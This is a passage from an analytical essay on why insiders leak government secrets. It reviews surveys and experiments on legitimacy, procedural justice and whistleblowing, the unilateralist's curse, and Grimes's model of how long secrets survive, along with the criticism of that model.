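The complainant also needs an answer. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board advises managers who find no wrongdoing to explain why, and to tell the employee that coming forward was right. It advises those who do find wrongdoing to describe what they did about it, as far as the law allows. A reasoned reply lets the employee tell a rejected complaint from an ignored one, the distinction that matters most in the Bayes calculation. Secrecy makes such a reply harder to give, because a complainant who has left the agency, as Binney had, may no longer have the clearance to read the findings.

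Protection from reprisal is the hardest requirement to meet in secret work. Legal protection in the United States has depended on technical conditions, and the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010) explains that an employee who fails to meet one can lose the right to redress from the Board. At the time, for example, telling a wrongdoer about his own misconduct did not count as a disclosure, although 7% of the British callers had first raised their concern with the wrongdoer.

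Security clearances created another gap. NSA employees could not keep their jobs without a clearance, but when the Department of Defense Inspector General examined Drake's treatment, the courts and the Board had no authority to review the loss of one as a personnel action. The inspector general did review the suspension of Drake's clearance, and found that the officials responsible had not known about his help with the audit, so they could not have been punishing him for it. The office did not examine his claim that managers had sidelined him in 2004 and 2005 because it considered those events too old to investigate.

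Anonymity would avoid some of these problems, and 80% of federal employees told the Board in 2010 that it would be important to them. But inspectors general warned the Board that managers can often work out from the details who complained, especially when only a handful of people know the facts. In a secret programme, the group who know is often that small.

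## Surveys and experiments on legitimacy and rule-breaking

Surveys can include people who reject an authority but still obey it. The main studies cover everyday workplace rules and the reporting of wrongdoing. None measures the leaking of real secrets, so it is unclear how far their results apply to leakers.

### Legitimacy and the fear of punishment

In 2005 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Steven Blader published two studies comparing explanations of why employees follow rules. One explanation is that managers watch them and reward or punish what they see. The other is that employees think the people in charge are entitled to make the rules, or that the company's values match their own.

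In an article for New York University's Stern School of Business, Blader and Tyler describe research that began with a survey of 540 employees of a multinational bank. The employees rated how often they followed their supervisor's policies, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they neglected work rules. To measure legitimacy, Blader and Tyler asked whether employees agreed with statements such as "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". They also asked how closely supervisors watched them and how much it would hurt to be caught. Legitimacy and shared values predicted rule-following better than the risk and consequences of getting caught.

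The second study covered employees in many industries across the United States, and its results were more mixed. Legitimacy still predicted every kind of rule-following, but so did the expectation of detection. Monitoring and sanctions mattered more than legitimacy and shared values for ordinary compliance, but less for deliberate rule-breaking and for following rules when nobody was watching. The latter findings are more relevant to leaking because keeping a secret mostly means following a rule unwatched.

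The questions overlap, however. Someone who thinks that disobeying a supervisor is rarely justified will probably also report following the supervisor's policies, and the two answers may reflect a single attitude. Tyler and Blader partly addressed this by asking some of the supervisors to rate their employees, but supervisors could not rate behavior they did not observe.

In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, Tyler (2005) argues that deterrence is generally fairly weak. He cites an estimate from his earlier work with Blader that workplace incentives explain about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour, and a review in which Robert MacCoun found that deterrence explained about 5% of the variation in drug use.

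These figures are poor evidence about penalties that everyone faces, because a survey can detect a penalty's effect only if some people fear it more than others do. If all clearance holders expected to go to prison for leaking, fear of prison would explain none of the differences between them, even if it were the main reason they all kept quiet.

Son (2011) made a similar comparison for information security policies, which are closer to secrecy than most office rules. In a survey of 602 American employees, intrinsic motives such as perceived legitimacy explained significantly more of the variation in compliance than fear of sanctions and other extrinsic motives. But people often break security rules, for example by writing a password on a sticky note, for convenience rather than in protest.

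### Police officers and soldiers

Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007), in *Armed, and Dangerous (?)*, surveyed 209 police officers and federal agents and 210 American soldiers serving in Iraq. Their questionnaire measured legitimacy separately from whether the organisation's values matched respondents' own. This is especially useful because the two beliefs are hard to tell apart in case histories.

The table shows how strongly each belief predicted three kinds of behaviour, after allowing for the other belief, incentives and personal characteristics such as age and education. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

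| Group and behaviour | Legitimacy | Shared values | Incentives and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers: meeting job requirements | 0.11 | 0.48* | −0.09 |
| Officers: following the organisation's rules | 0.28* | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Officers: following policies voluntarily | 0.34* | 0.24* | −0.02 |
| Soldiers: meeting job requirements | 0.40* | 0.18* | −0.03 |
| Soldiers: following the organisation's rules | 0.55* | 0.01 | 0.09 |
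| Soldiers: following policies voluntarily | 0.56* | 0.15* | 0.18* |

The coefficients appear to be standardised. If so, a soldier who scored one standard deviation above average on legitimacy would score about 0.56 standard deviations higher on voluntary rule-following, other things being equal. Voluntary rule-following here includes following a policy when nobody is around to check.

On that measure, legitimacy was a stronger predictor than shared values in both groups. This fits Niels Bohr's deference to Roosevelt and Churchill over the atomic bomb. It also supports the idea that people who disagree with a policy are less likely to leak it than people who think no one has the right to keep it secret.

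The evidence has serious weaknesses. Supervisors and commanders helped distribute the questionnaires, and participants invited others, so nobody knows how many people declined. The answers were anonymous, but a soldier might still hesitate to admit disobedience on a form that came through a commander. Tyler, Callahan and Frost also caution that they surveyed everyone only once, so they cannot be sure what caused what. For example, people who break rules may decide afterwards that their bosses never deserved obedience.

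The full model explained 54% of the variation in rule-following among soldiers, 23% among city police and only 13% among federal agents. Tyler, Callahan and Frost suggest that the model works best where people most often have to control their use of violence. If so, it should work less well for analysts and engineers, who mostly do desk work.

### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is people's sense that an authority makes decisions through a fair process. People accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the process was fair. For example, Kim and Mauborgne found that managers of multinational companies' subsidiaries were more willing to accept head office's strategy when they thought head office had decided it fairly.

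Tyler's explanation is that people treat the process as evidence of their standing in the group. A manager who listens, checks the facts and explains a refusal still shows the employee some respect. Tyler, Callahan and Frost divide procedural justice into the quality of decisions, which should be neutral, consistent and based on facts, and the quality of treatment, which should be polite and respect people's rights. Employees judge both by the organisation's formal rules and by how their own superiors behave.

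Both officers and soldiers were more likely to regard the organisation as legitimate if they thought the procedures were fair. Pay, favourable outcomes and a fair distribution of rewards made no significant difference to legitimacy. How people's immediate superiors treated them was the component of procedural fairness that mattered most, once the researchers allowed for whether outcomes were fair.

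But procedural justice, outcomes, pay and personal characteristics together explained only 11% of the variation in legitimacy among officers and 19% among soldiers. Tyler also acknowledges that not all research on procedural justice has supported it.

Procedural justice gives an agency a reason to hear objections to secrecy even when it intends to reject them. A fair hearing might persuade an insider who expected to be ignored that the agency takes the objection seriously, but it is less likely to satisfy someone who thinks the public should decide. The surveys cover how an organisation treats its own members, while Kwoka's criticism of American secrecy rules is largely about how the rules treat people outside the organisation. Daniel Ellsberg objected to the deception of Congress and the public, which better treatment at work would not have changed.

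### Fairness and loyalty among whistleblowers

Research on whistleblowing deals with a riskier decision than whether to follow office rules. But unlike leakers, most whistleblowers report to a manager or another authorised recipient, so they are often following a rule rather than breaking one.

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, argue that whistleblowers have to choose between fairness to everyone and loyalty to their own group. They first asked 83 online workers about these values and their willingness to report seven offences, ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report the offenders. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in these values accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness to report.

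To test whether the values affect the decision, Waytz and colleagues ran two experiments, with 142 and then 151 other people. They randomly assigned participants to write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Writing in favour of fairness raised willingness to report by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second. The essays had the most effect when the offender was a friend or relative and hardly any when the offender was a stranger.

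Another experiment used an apparently real offence instead of a hypothetical one. Researchers asked 157 online workers to write about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, and then to do a short typing task. They showed each person some shoddy work, supposedly by the previous participant, and asked whether to block that participant from future studies and whether the participant had broken any rules. On a seven-point scale combining the two answers, the fairness group averaged 4.36 and the loyalty group 3.72.

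This is fairly good evidence that thinking about fairness can make people more willing to report someone. But the participants faced no consequences for reporting, and they decided within minutes of writing the essay. An insider considering a leak may have months to think about the reasons for and against it.

Loyalty can also encourage people to report. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalty to a narrow group, such as their workplace, and loyalty to a wider group that includes it. Reminding people of the wider group may remove some of the psychological barriers to reporting. Edward Snowden's appeal to the Constitution fits this account.

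### What predicted reporting in the US government

The best evidence about people who had actually reported wrongdoing comes from the 2010 survey of federal employees that also asked what would affect their decision to speak up. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analysed the responses in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*. Most of the 42,020 people in the sample had not seen any wrongdoing in the past year. The key comparison is between 1,764 witnesses who reported it to someone able to act and 1,312 who did not report it at all.

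Dungan and colleagues grouped the survey questions into 14 factors and estimated how each one changed the odds of reporting. Of these witnesses, 57% reported. The table uses some of the estimates to show what that percentage would become if a factor rose by one point on its four- or five-point scale.

| Factor that rises by one point | Odds multiplied by | Share who report |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 1.32 | 64% |
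| Belief that the organisation is fair | 1.13 | 60% |
| Fear of reprisal | 1.00 | 57% |
| Concern about loyalty | 0.88 | 54% |
| Importance of protection and anonymity | 0.85 | 53% |
| Doubts about proof or seriousness | 0.83 | 53% |

Concern for others had the largest effect of the 14 factors, though a modest one. Dungan and colleagues measured this concern with statements such as "Meaningful public service is important to me", and agreeing with such statements is very different from objecting to secrecy.

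The finding on fairness is more relevant because perceived fairness is close to procedural justice. Employees who thought their organisation fair were more likely to report wrongdoing, and more likely to keep the report inside the agency. About 80% of those who reported used only internal channels, and a one-point rise in perceived fairness would raise that to about 82%. Together with Tyler's surveys, this suggests that a fair organisation might receive more reports, with a slightly smaller share going to outsiders.

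Few complaints could therefore mean that there is little wrongdoing, or that employees who see it don't trust the organisation enough to report it.

Neither concern for others nor the importance people placed on awards, promotion and other job benefits significantly predicted whether they reported outside their organization, to a regulator, a union, Congress or the press. Those who did were apparently no more selfish than those who told their managers. About three-quarters of the people who reported externally had also reported internally.

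The employees answered after they had decided whether to report, so those who had spoken up may have described themselves as more public-spirited to fit that decision. Dungan and colleagues checked this with a second survey of 150 online workers, who answered questions about their values before they knew that whistleblowing would come up. Concern for others and loyalty again predicted the answers about whistleblowing, but this time the workers said only what they would do.

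In the published figures, the average federal employee scored 2.3 out of 5 on concern for others, which would mean that the typical public servant disagreed that public service mattered. That is hard to believe and may be a misprint or a coding error. The main conclusion probably still holds, because the second survey found the same pattern in different people.

### Intentions and actions

People who say they would report wrongdoing often don't. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. They found that personal characteristics, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing were each better predictors of whether people said they would report wrongdoing than of whether they had reported it.

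In the federal survey, for example, employees who feared reprisal more were less likely to say they would report wrongdoing, but among those who had actually witnessed wrongdoing, that fear made almost no difference to whether they reported it. Fear may still matter, because witnesses who put more weight on protection and anonymity were less likely to have reported.

The studies also disagree about how personal ties affect reporting. In the experiments by Waytz and colleagues, people were less willing to report friends and relatives than strangers. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found, to their surprise, that people closer to a wrongdoer were more likely to say they would report them. Closeness may mean something different at work, where the person nearest to a fraud often has the best evidence of it and the most to lose from being blamed.

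Many researchers warn that intentions predict behaviour poorly, but Oelrich (2021) points out in *Intention without action* that they have rarely tested this. Comparing intentions in one study with actions in another gives weak evidence, because the people and offences also differ.

A laboratory experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange, which Dungan and colleagues cite, offers a cleaner comparison. The experimenter asked 149 participants to help persuade other students to join a harmful study of sensory deprivation. The participants could comply, refuse or report the request to a higher authority. About 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported it. When the researchers asked another 138 people to predict their own behaviour, only 4% expected to comply.

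Participants who defied the experimenter faced some awkwardness and perhaps lost a few minutes. Leakers can face far worse consequences, so the gap between what people say they would do and what they do could be even wider for leaking. Personality measures did not distinguish those who complied from those who refused or reported, which suggests that it would be hard to identify future leakers with a questionnaire.

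In later versions of the experiment, 600 students were more likely to disobey when other rebels were nearby or when someone had already objected. Ellsberg had both kinds of encouragement, from Randy Kehler's example and Anthony Russo's help with the photocopying. Most insiders have fewer people to talk to, and secrecy rules may prevent leaks partly by keeping those who share doubts from finding each other.

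### From workplace rules to secrets

In both the surveys and the experiments, people's values affect whether they follow rules and report wrongdoing, and self-interest doesn't fully explain their behavior. The results on incentives are less consistent. In surveys, rewards and punishments tend to matter less than legitimacy or moral concern. But in a laboratory experiment reported in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), offering people money made them significantly more likely to report lawbreaking. The prospect of other people's approval or disapproval also changed their decisions.

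The experiment tests the effect of incentives better than the surveys do, because the researchers gave some people more to gain than others, whereas employees in one organisation usually face much the same penalties. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that legitimacy matters, but weak evidence that it matters more than deterrence. Leaking carries much harsher penalties than a bad performance review, so deterrence could easily be the stronger influence on leakers.

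The surveys also measure legitimacy too broadly. Their questions are about whether managers or the organisation as a whole deserve obedience. Such a general measure could miss someone like Snowden, who might have given the NSA a respectable score on everything except its surveillance programmes. It could also raise a false alarm about an employee who dislikes every manager but has no objection to keeping documents classified.

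Leaking is also far rarer than anything these studies measure. On the earlier generous estimate, about 1 in 5 million clearance holders makes a principled leak each year. If even 1 in 1,000 insiders who reject an authority leaked each year, their rate would be 5,000 times the average for clearance holders. The strongest factor in the federal survey was concern for others, and moving from the bottom to the top of that scale only tripled the odds of reporting. Rejecting the legitimacy of a specific secret might affect leaking much more than general attitudes affect ordinary behaviour, but nothing in these studies suggests a 5,000-fold effect.

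A better study would ask people with access to a particular secret whether anyone had the right to keep it, and then follow them for several years. It would need to record complaints, resignations and conversations with colleagues as well as leaks, because even a large sample might include no leakers. It would also need to prevent the agency from tracing answers, since people with the strongest objections would otherwise have the most reason to hide them.

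## Formal models of a single dissenter among many insiders

Surveys describe typical insiders, but a single atypical insider can expose a secret. Mathematical models can show how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret, although the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) starts from a known problem with auctions. When many bidders guess the value of the same item, the winner is usually someone who guessed too high. Similarly, if several well-meaning people could each leak a secret, whoever leaks it is likely to be the person who most overestimates the benefits.

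One example from Bostrom and colleagues involves an objection to secrecy. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy let a security elite make policy without public scrutiny. They pieced together the mechanism and published it, arguing that weakening the secrecy mattered more than the help publication might give countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. The staff were not insiders, but they reasoned like principled leakers and made the technology public. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

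In the model, N people can each make a disclosure whose true value to the world is V, which is negative if the disclosure would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V. Each person forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and discloses if the estimate is positive. If the errors are independent, and F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, then for a harmful disclosure:

p = 1 − F(−V)

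P(at least one person discloses) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that one person misjudges. The secret survives only if all N people judge correctly, which has probability (1 − p)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person then misjudges only if their error is greater than +1, so p is about 0.16. With five people, the chance of a disclosure is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 0.58. With 20 people, it is about 0.97. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and on average about 17 people in a group of 20 judge correctly.

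The next table gives the chance of disclosure for more harmful secrets, with errors of the same size.

| True value of disclosure | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 13% |

Insiders are less likely to disclose something very harmful, because they would have to overestimate the value of disclosing it by more. This is reassuring only if they judge large harms as accurately as small ones. If their errors about a disclosure worth −2 were twice as large, it would be as likely as a disclosure worth −1 is in the table.

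The model greatly overestimates how often people leak because it assumes that everyone who thinks a disclosure would do good goes ahead with it. Suppose only 0.2% of the people who misjudged a disclosure worth −1 leaked it, the same share as in the invented organisation. The chance of a leak would then be 0.6% with 20 insiders and 27% with 1,000. For most secrets, the curse is a serious problem only when many people have access.

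### Shared information and shared mistakes

If the insiders could pool their estimates, the errors would partly cancel out. The average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 1, so a group that acted on its average would make a disclosure worth −1 only about 1% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues assume independent errors in their calculations, but people who took the same training and read the same briefings are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose half the variance in each person's error comes from a source they all share, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two people's errors. The table compares the chance of making a disclosure worth −1 under different ways of deciding.

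| Who decides | 5 people, independent errors | 20 people, independent errors | 5 people, correlated errors | 20 people, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who thinks it would do good | 58% | 97% | 41% | 65% |
| One person, chosen arbitrarily | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| The group, using its average estimate | 1% | Under 0.001% | 10% | 8% |

Shared mistakes make lone action less dangerous, because extra people add fewer new chances of error. They also make group judgement less reliable, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. With a correlation of 0.5, even an enormous group that averaged its judgements would make the harmful disclosure about 8% of the time. If the errors were perfectly correlated, every method would give 16%, so the curse would not arise.

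### What the remedies ask of an insider

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone should become less willing to do so. The change should be large enough that, if everyone in the group did the same, its members would no longer act alone too often. They describe three ways to follow the principle, and an insider whose colleagues have stayed silent would have to do something different under each.

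The insider's most obvious option is to talk to the colleagues and find out why they are silent. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical, because the insider may not know who else could leak, and sharing the relevant facts may itself be the disputed act. Even fully informed people may still disagree.

An insider who can't ask the others could still discount their own judgement. Their decision to leak matters only if nobody else leaks, so they should estimate the disclosure's value assuming that everyone else has decided against it. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. For four people facing a disclosure worth −1, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance of a leak from about 50% to 9%. It does little to prevent a disclosure worth +1, which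 at least one of the four would still make about 94% of the time.

This reasoning can greatly reduce an insider's confidence. Suppose a disclosure is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five insiders independently has a 75% chance of judging it correctly. An insider who favours it should at first be 75% confident. If the other four are silent because they judged it harmful, that confidence should fall to about 4%.

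But the others' silence is informative only if they would have acted had they favoured disclosure. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses game theory to explain the difficulty. If all the insiders defer to one another's silence, they will all stay silent whatever they think, and nobody can learn anything from it. Each then has reason to rely on their own judgement again. One stable solution is for those who favour disclosure to act only some of the time. With 15 insiders who are each right 75% of the time, and who care equally about both kinds of mistake, each one in favour should act with a probability of about 15%. The chance of a harmful disclosure is then about 43%, compared with 99% if everyone in favour acted. If the insiders could talk and take a majority vote, it would be 2%.

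Under the remaining approach, insiders keep their own opinion but do not act on it, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An insider might defer to existing laws and institutions, or press for a vote among the people able to act and accept the result. If a vote is impossible, they could imagine one and act only if they think a majority would approve. Microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the moratorium until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed guidelines for the work.

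Insiders who judge secrecy illegitimate may find it hard to defer to existing institutions, because the institution is often the one keeping the secret. A vote among insiders also doesn't answer the objection that the public should decide. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote, real or imagined, could include everyone the decision affects. But the public can't actually vote on a secret it doesn't know, so the insider would have to guess the result, and could easily guess that the public agrees with them.

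An insider who objects because they believe officials had no right to keep the secret may not be estimating the benefits of disclosure. Telling them that their estimate is probably too high would not answer their objection, though they might still accept that a fair procedure should decide the matter.

### Objections to deferring

Colleagues may stay silent because they are afraid or need their salaries, rather than because they think disclosure would be harmful. In the federal surveys, many silent witnesses were afraid or expected nothing to change.

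If fear stopped all but 1% of those who favoured the disclosure from making it, the silence of the other four insiders would reduce the insider's confidence from 75% to only about 74.6%, instead of to 4%. With 1,000 silent colleagues, the insider's confidence would still drop to about 2%, provided that the colleagues judged independently and the 1% figure was right. If the true figure was 0.01%, the silence of all 1,000 would hardly reduce the insider's confidence.

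Colleagues' private remarks are much better evidence. Theodore Hall acted alone, but if Saville Sax's story about Roy Glauber is true, Glauber would have taken Hall's side in an honest vote. An insider has a much better reason for doubt if a colleague has heard the argument for disclosure and explains why it is wrong.

The insiders may also agree with each other because of who joins and who stays. Agencies choose whom to clear, people who dislike secrecy may never apply, and some who come to dislike it resign. Bostrom and colleagues note a related problem with voting on whether to act. People who thought an act was wrong may never have acquired the means to do it, so a vote among those able to act would be biased towards action. A vote among insiders would probably be biased against leaking, because people who support secrecy are more likely to take and keep jobs that involve it.

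Institutions can also misjudge in favour of secrecy, particularly when the secret would embarrass them. Suppose everyone's estimates are one unit too low. If any one of five people could disclose alone, a disclosure worth −1 would then happen only 11% of the time, so the bias would remove most of the curse without any deference. If they took a majority vote instead, they would block half of all disclosures worth +1. Bostrom and colleagues accept in general terms that their principle would make matters worse in a group already biased against acting alone.

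They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, most of whose peers presumably did not think that leaking the Pentagon Papers would serve the common good. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among people with access, he would have kept quiet. One reply is to widen the vote to outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. Another is that people may remember the lone acts that turned out well and forget the failures.

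Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this against them. They answer that strong pressure to conform may have kept lone action too rare in the past. If so, the curse would have brought it closer to the right level. A 2017 blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform enough by instinct to cancel out the curse. The sensory deprivation experiment, in which most participants went along with the experimenter, gives this some support.

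### When deference makes sense

These objections are strongest when an insider wants to expose conduct. Colleagues who know about it may have taken part, and they often have careers to protect, so their silence is weak evidence that disclosure would be harmful. The objections are weaker when the disclosure would hand over technology that several independent groups have already decided to withhold, as the four governments with the hydrogen bomb had. Governments have selfish reasons for keeping a weapon to themselves, but they probably also know something about the danger of sharing it.

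Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that society often has safeguards against one person's mistake. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of enormous harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies, and he writes that future AI combines all three.

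Careful newspaper editors can check a leaker's judgement before publication. They can reject a document or remove a name, so a source who gives material only to them does not need to be as certain as one who posts it online. But the curse can apply to newspapers too. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, the more journalists have a document, the more likely it is that one will publish it.

Bostrom and colleagues also find that the curse is milder when people can reverse an act, though a mistake may do damage before anyone notices it, and undoing it can be expensive. Congress can restore a surveillance programme that it ended because of a misleading leak, but nobody can take back a leaked bomb design or set of model weights. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. After war broke out he confided in colleagues, and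 according to Bostrom and colleagues this set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the American project, but he couldn't take back what he had told his colleagues.

An insider who stays silent, by contrast, can still leak later. This is a reason to wait when a leak would be permanent, though people may be harmed in the meantime. Waiting also does not make the secret safe, because everyone with access gets another chance to misjudge. If five people reconsidered a disclosure worth −1 once a year for four years, with new and independent errors each time, the risk of a leak would be 97%, the same as if 20 people decided once.

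### How long secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled the survival of secrets to test theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He was not interested in whether a leak would do good, and he included accidents as well as deliberate disclosures. If each of N people has a chance p of exposing the secret in a given year, then the chance that at least one does so is:

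φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the average number of exposures per year. The chance that the secret has come out within t years is then:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

To estimate p, he used three secrets that insiders had exposed, and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The secrets were PRISM, an NSA surveillance programme that Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic science, which the agent Frederic Whitehurst reported.

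| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about 1 in 244,000 a year, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. It falls within the wide range estimated earlier for American clearance holders, but the two are hard to compare because that range covers people with any clearance and counts only principled leaks.

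At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance that a secret known to 1,000 people comes out within ten years is:

φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^1,000 ≈ 0.0041

L = 1 − e^(−10 × 0.0041) ≈ 0.04, or 4%

At the FBI rate it would be 89%. Because the result depends so much on which case supplies the rate, the model is not much use for predicting how long a particular secret will last. The 4% is also hard to reconcile with Grimes's conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. He reached that conclusion partly by counting a conspiracy as untenable once its chance of exposure passed 5%, a risk many conspirators would happily accept.

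Small groups keep secrets even longer. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that a secret known to 100 people would have about a 4% chance of coming out within a century, and that this chance would take about 7,300 years to reach 95%.

### Criticism of Grimes's model

Readers found a mathematical mistake within days. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes's curves showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling, even though a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the formula by adding up the risk over time. The results for groups of constant size, including the example of 1,000 people, did not change.

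Another commenter raised a problem that is harder to fix, objecting that three cases are too few to estimate a general leak rate, especially when one rate is about 60 times the others. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) later used the same lowest estimate without adding any cases.

The most detailed criticism is in Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Hagen points out that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the ones that didn't. This makes the estimated rate too high.

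Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole staffs as insiders. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM was the NSA's total workforce, although far fewer people would have known about the programme. If only 300 had known, the leak rate per insider would be 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledged that he had deliberately overcounted to keep his estimate of the rate low. But he also counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak when he assessed the theory that the moon landings were faked, and this makes exposure look more likely. Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been enough to fake them. The missing secrets and the inflated staff numbers bias the leak rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

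Grimes counted only the 25 years of the Tuskegee study when doctors were withholding an effective treatment. Hagen argues that the study was unethical from the start, so all 40 years should count. He seems right about the ethics, but this correction matters less than his other points. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee rate from 4.2 to 2.6 per million, which would reduce the 4% in the example to about 3%.

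A leak may also fail to expose anything. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress got involved, but little changed. Snowden had documents to prove his claims. Hagen also notes that researchers published articles about the Tuskegee study in medical journals while it was going on, and that Peter Buxtun, the health official who exposed it, had tried several times before he succeeded. The model would be more useful if it separated the chance that someone talks from the chance that anyone believes them.

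Grimes also assumes that people leak independently, but Snowden knew what had happened to Thomas Drake and drew lessons from it. One leak can encourage others or prompt an agency to tighten its security.

The formula is still useful for comparing precautions. When p is small, the chance of exposure is roughly p × N × t, so halving the number of people who know a secret reduces the risk about as much as halving each person's chance of leaking. Grimes suspects that long-lived secrets survive mainly because few people know them. An agency may therefore find it easier to restrict access than to persuade insiders that its secrecy is legitimate. But restricting access leaves fewer people to point out mistakes, and may shut out inspectors or legislators who could hear complaints.

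## Moral arguments for and against breaking secrecy

Philosophers and lawyers who write about leaks mostly accept that an insider is sometimes right to break secrecy. They disagree about when, about whether the insider must stand trial, and about who gets to decide. Most are thinking of people like Ellsberg and Snowden, who exposed government conduct, so their arguments would have to be adapted to apply to someone like Theodore Hall.

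### Secrets that voters have authorised

The political theorist Rahul Sagar defends secrecy in his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*. A democracy may choose to spy on a hostile government, but it can't debate the details in public without exposing the operation, so voters leave them to the people they elect. An official who leaks overrides that arrangement without having been elected. Sagar, as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, thinks such decisions belong with people or institutions that citizens have endorsed, directly or indirectly.

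The official probably also knows only some of the relevant facts. Shafer (2014) reports in *Live and Let Leak* that Sagar would keep leaking illegal because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. A leak can also take a choice away from the public it is supposed to inform. Suppose voters learn from a leak that their government is listening to a foreign leader's calls, and decide that they approve. They can't choose to continue the surveillance if the leader has already changed phones.

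Sagar still doesn't conclude that insiders should always keep quiet. According to Aftergood's (2014) review of *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar thinks the American Constitution let presidents keep secrets without settling how anyone would know whether they were doing so responsibly. Legislators and judges depend on the executive for information, so a leak may be the only way to reveal what the executive hides from them. Sagar calls leaking "bitter medicine", partly because the public can't be sure which leaks to believe.

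Sagar would excuse a leaker morally, though not legally, on five conditions. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and be as limited as possible. The leaker must also act openly, unless the wrongdoing is gross enough to excuse anonymity. Shafer finds these conditions impractical and too restrictive, and thinks Sagar overestimates the damage leaks do.

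People can apply the same conditions and reach opposite verdicts. Aftergood thinks Snowden met most if not all of them, while Sagar thinks he failed, largely because they define "abuse" differently. Sagar means a breach of the law, and he points out that all three branches of government had approved the surveillance. Aftergood counts the collection of phone records as an abuse because so many people considered it one. The Second Circuit later found that Congress had never authorised the phone-records programme, which is a problem for Sagar's argument because it means that secret official approval was weak evidence that the programme was lawful. A *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015) in Ethics & International Affairs also accuses Sagar of caricaturing Snowden's views.

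### Political vigilantism

Delmas starts from a similar view of democracy but permits more. She thinks citizens of a democracy have decided together, through their institutions, who may use the state's power and who may keep its secrets, and that they have a moral duty to respect that decision. A government whistleblower breaches state secrecy to challenge how officials use their power, which she calls political vigilantism. In her view, this is wrong unless something outweighs the duty. Where a state is not democratic, the duty is weak or absent, so a Soviet dissident needed little or no justification for breaking secrecy.

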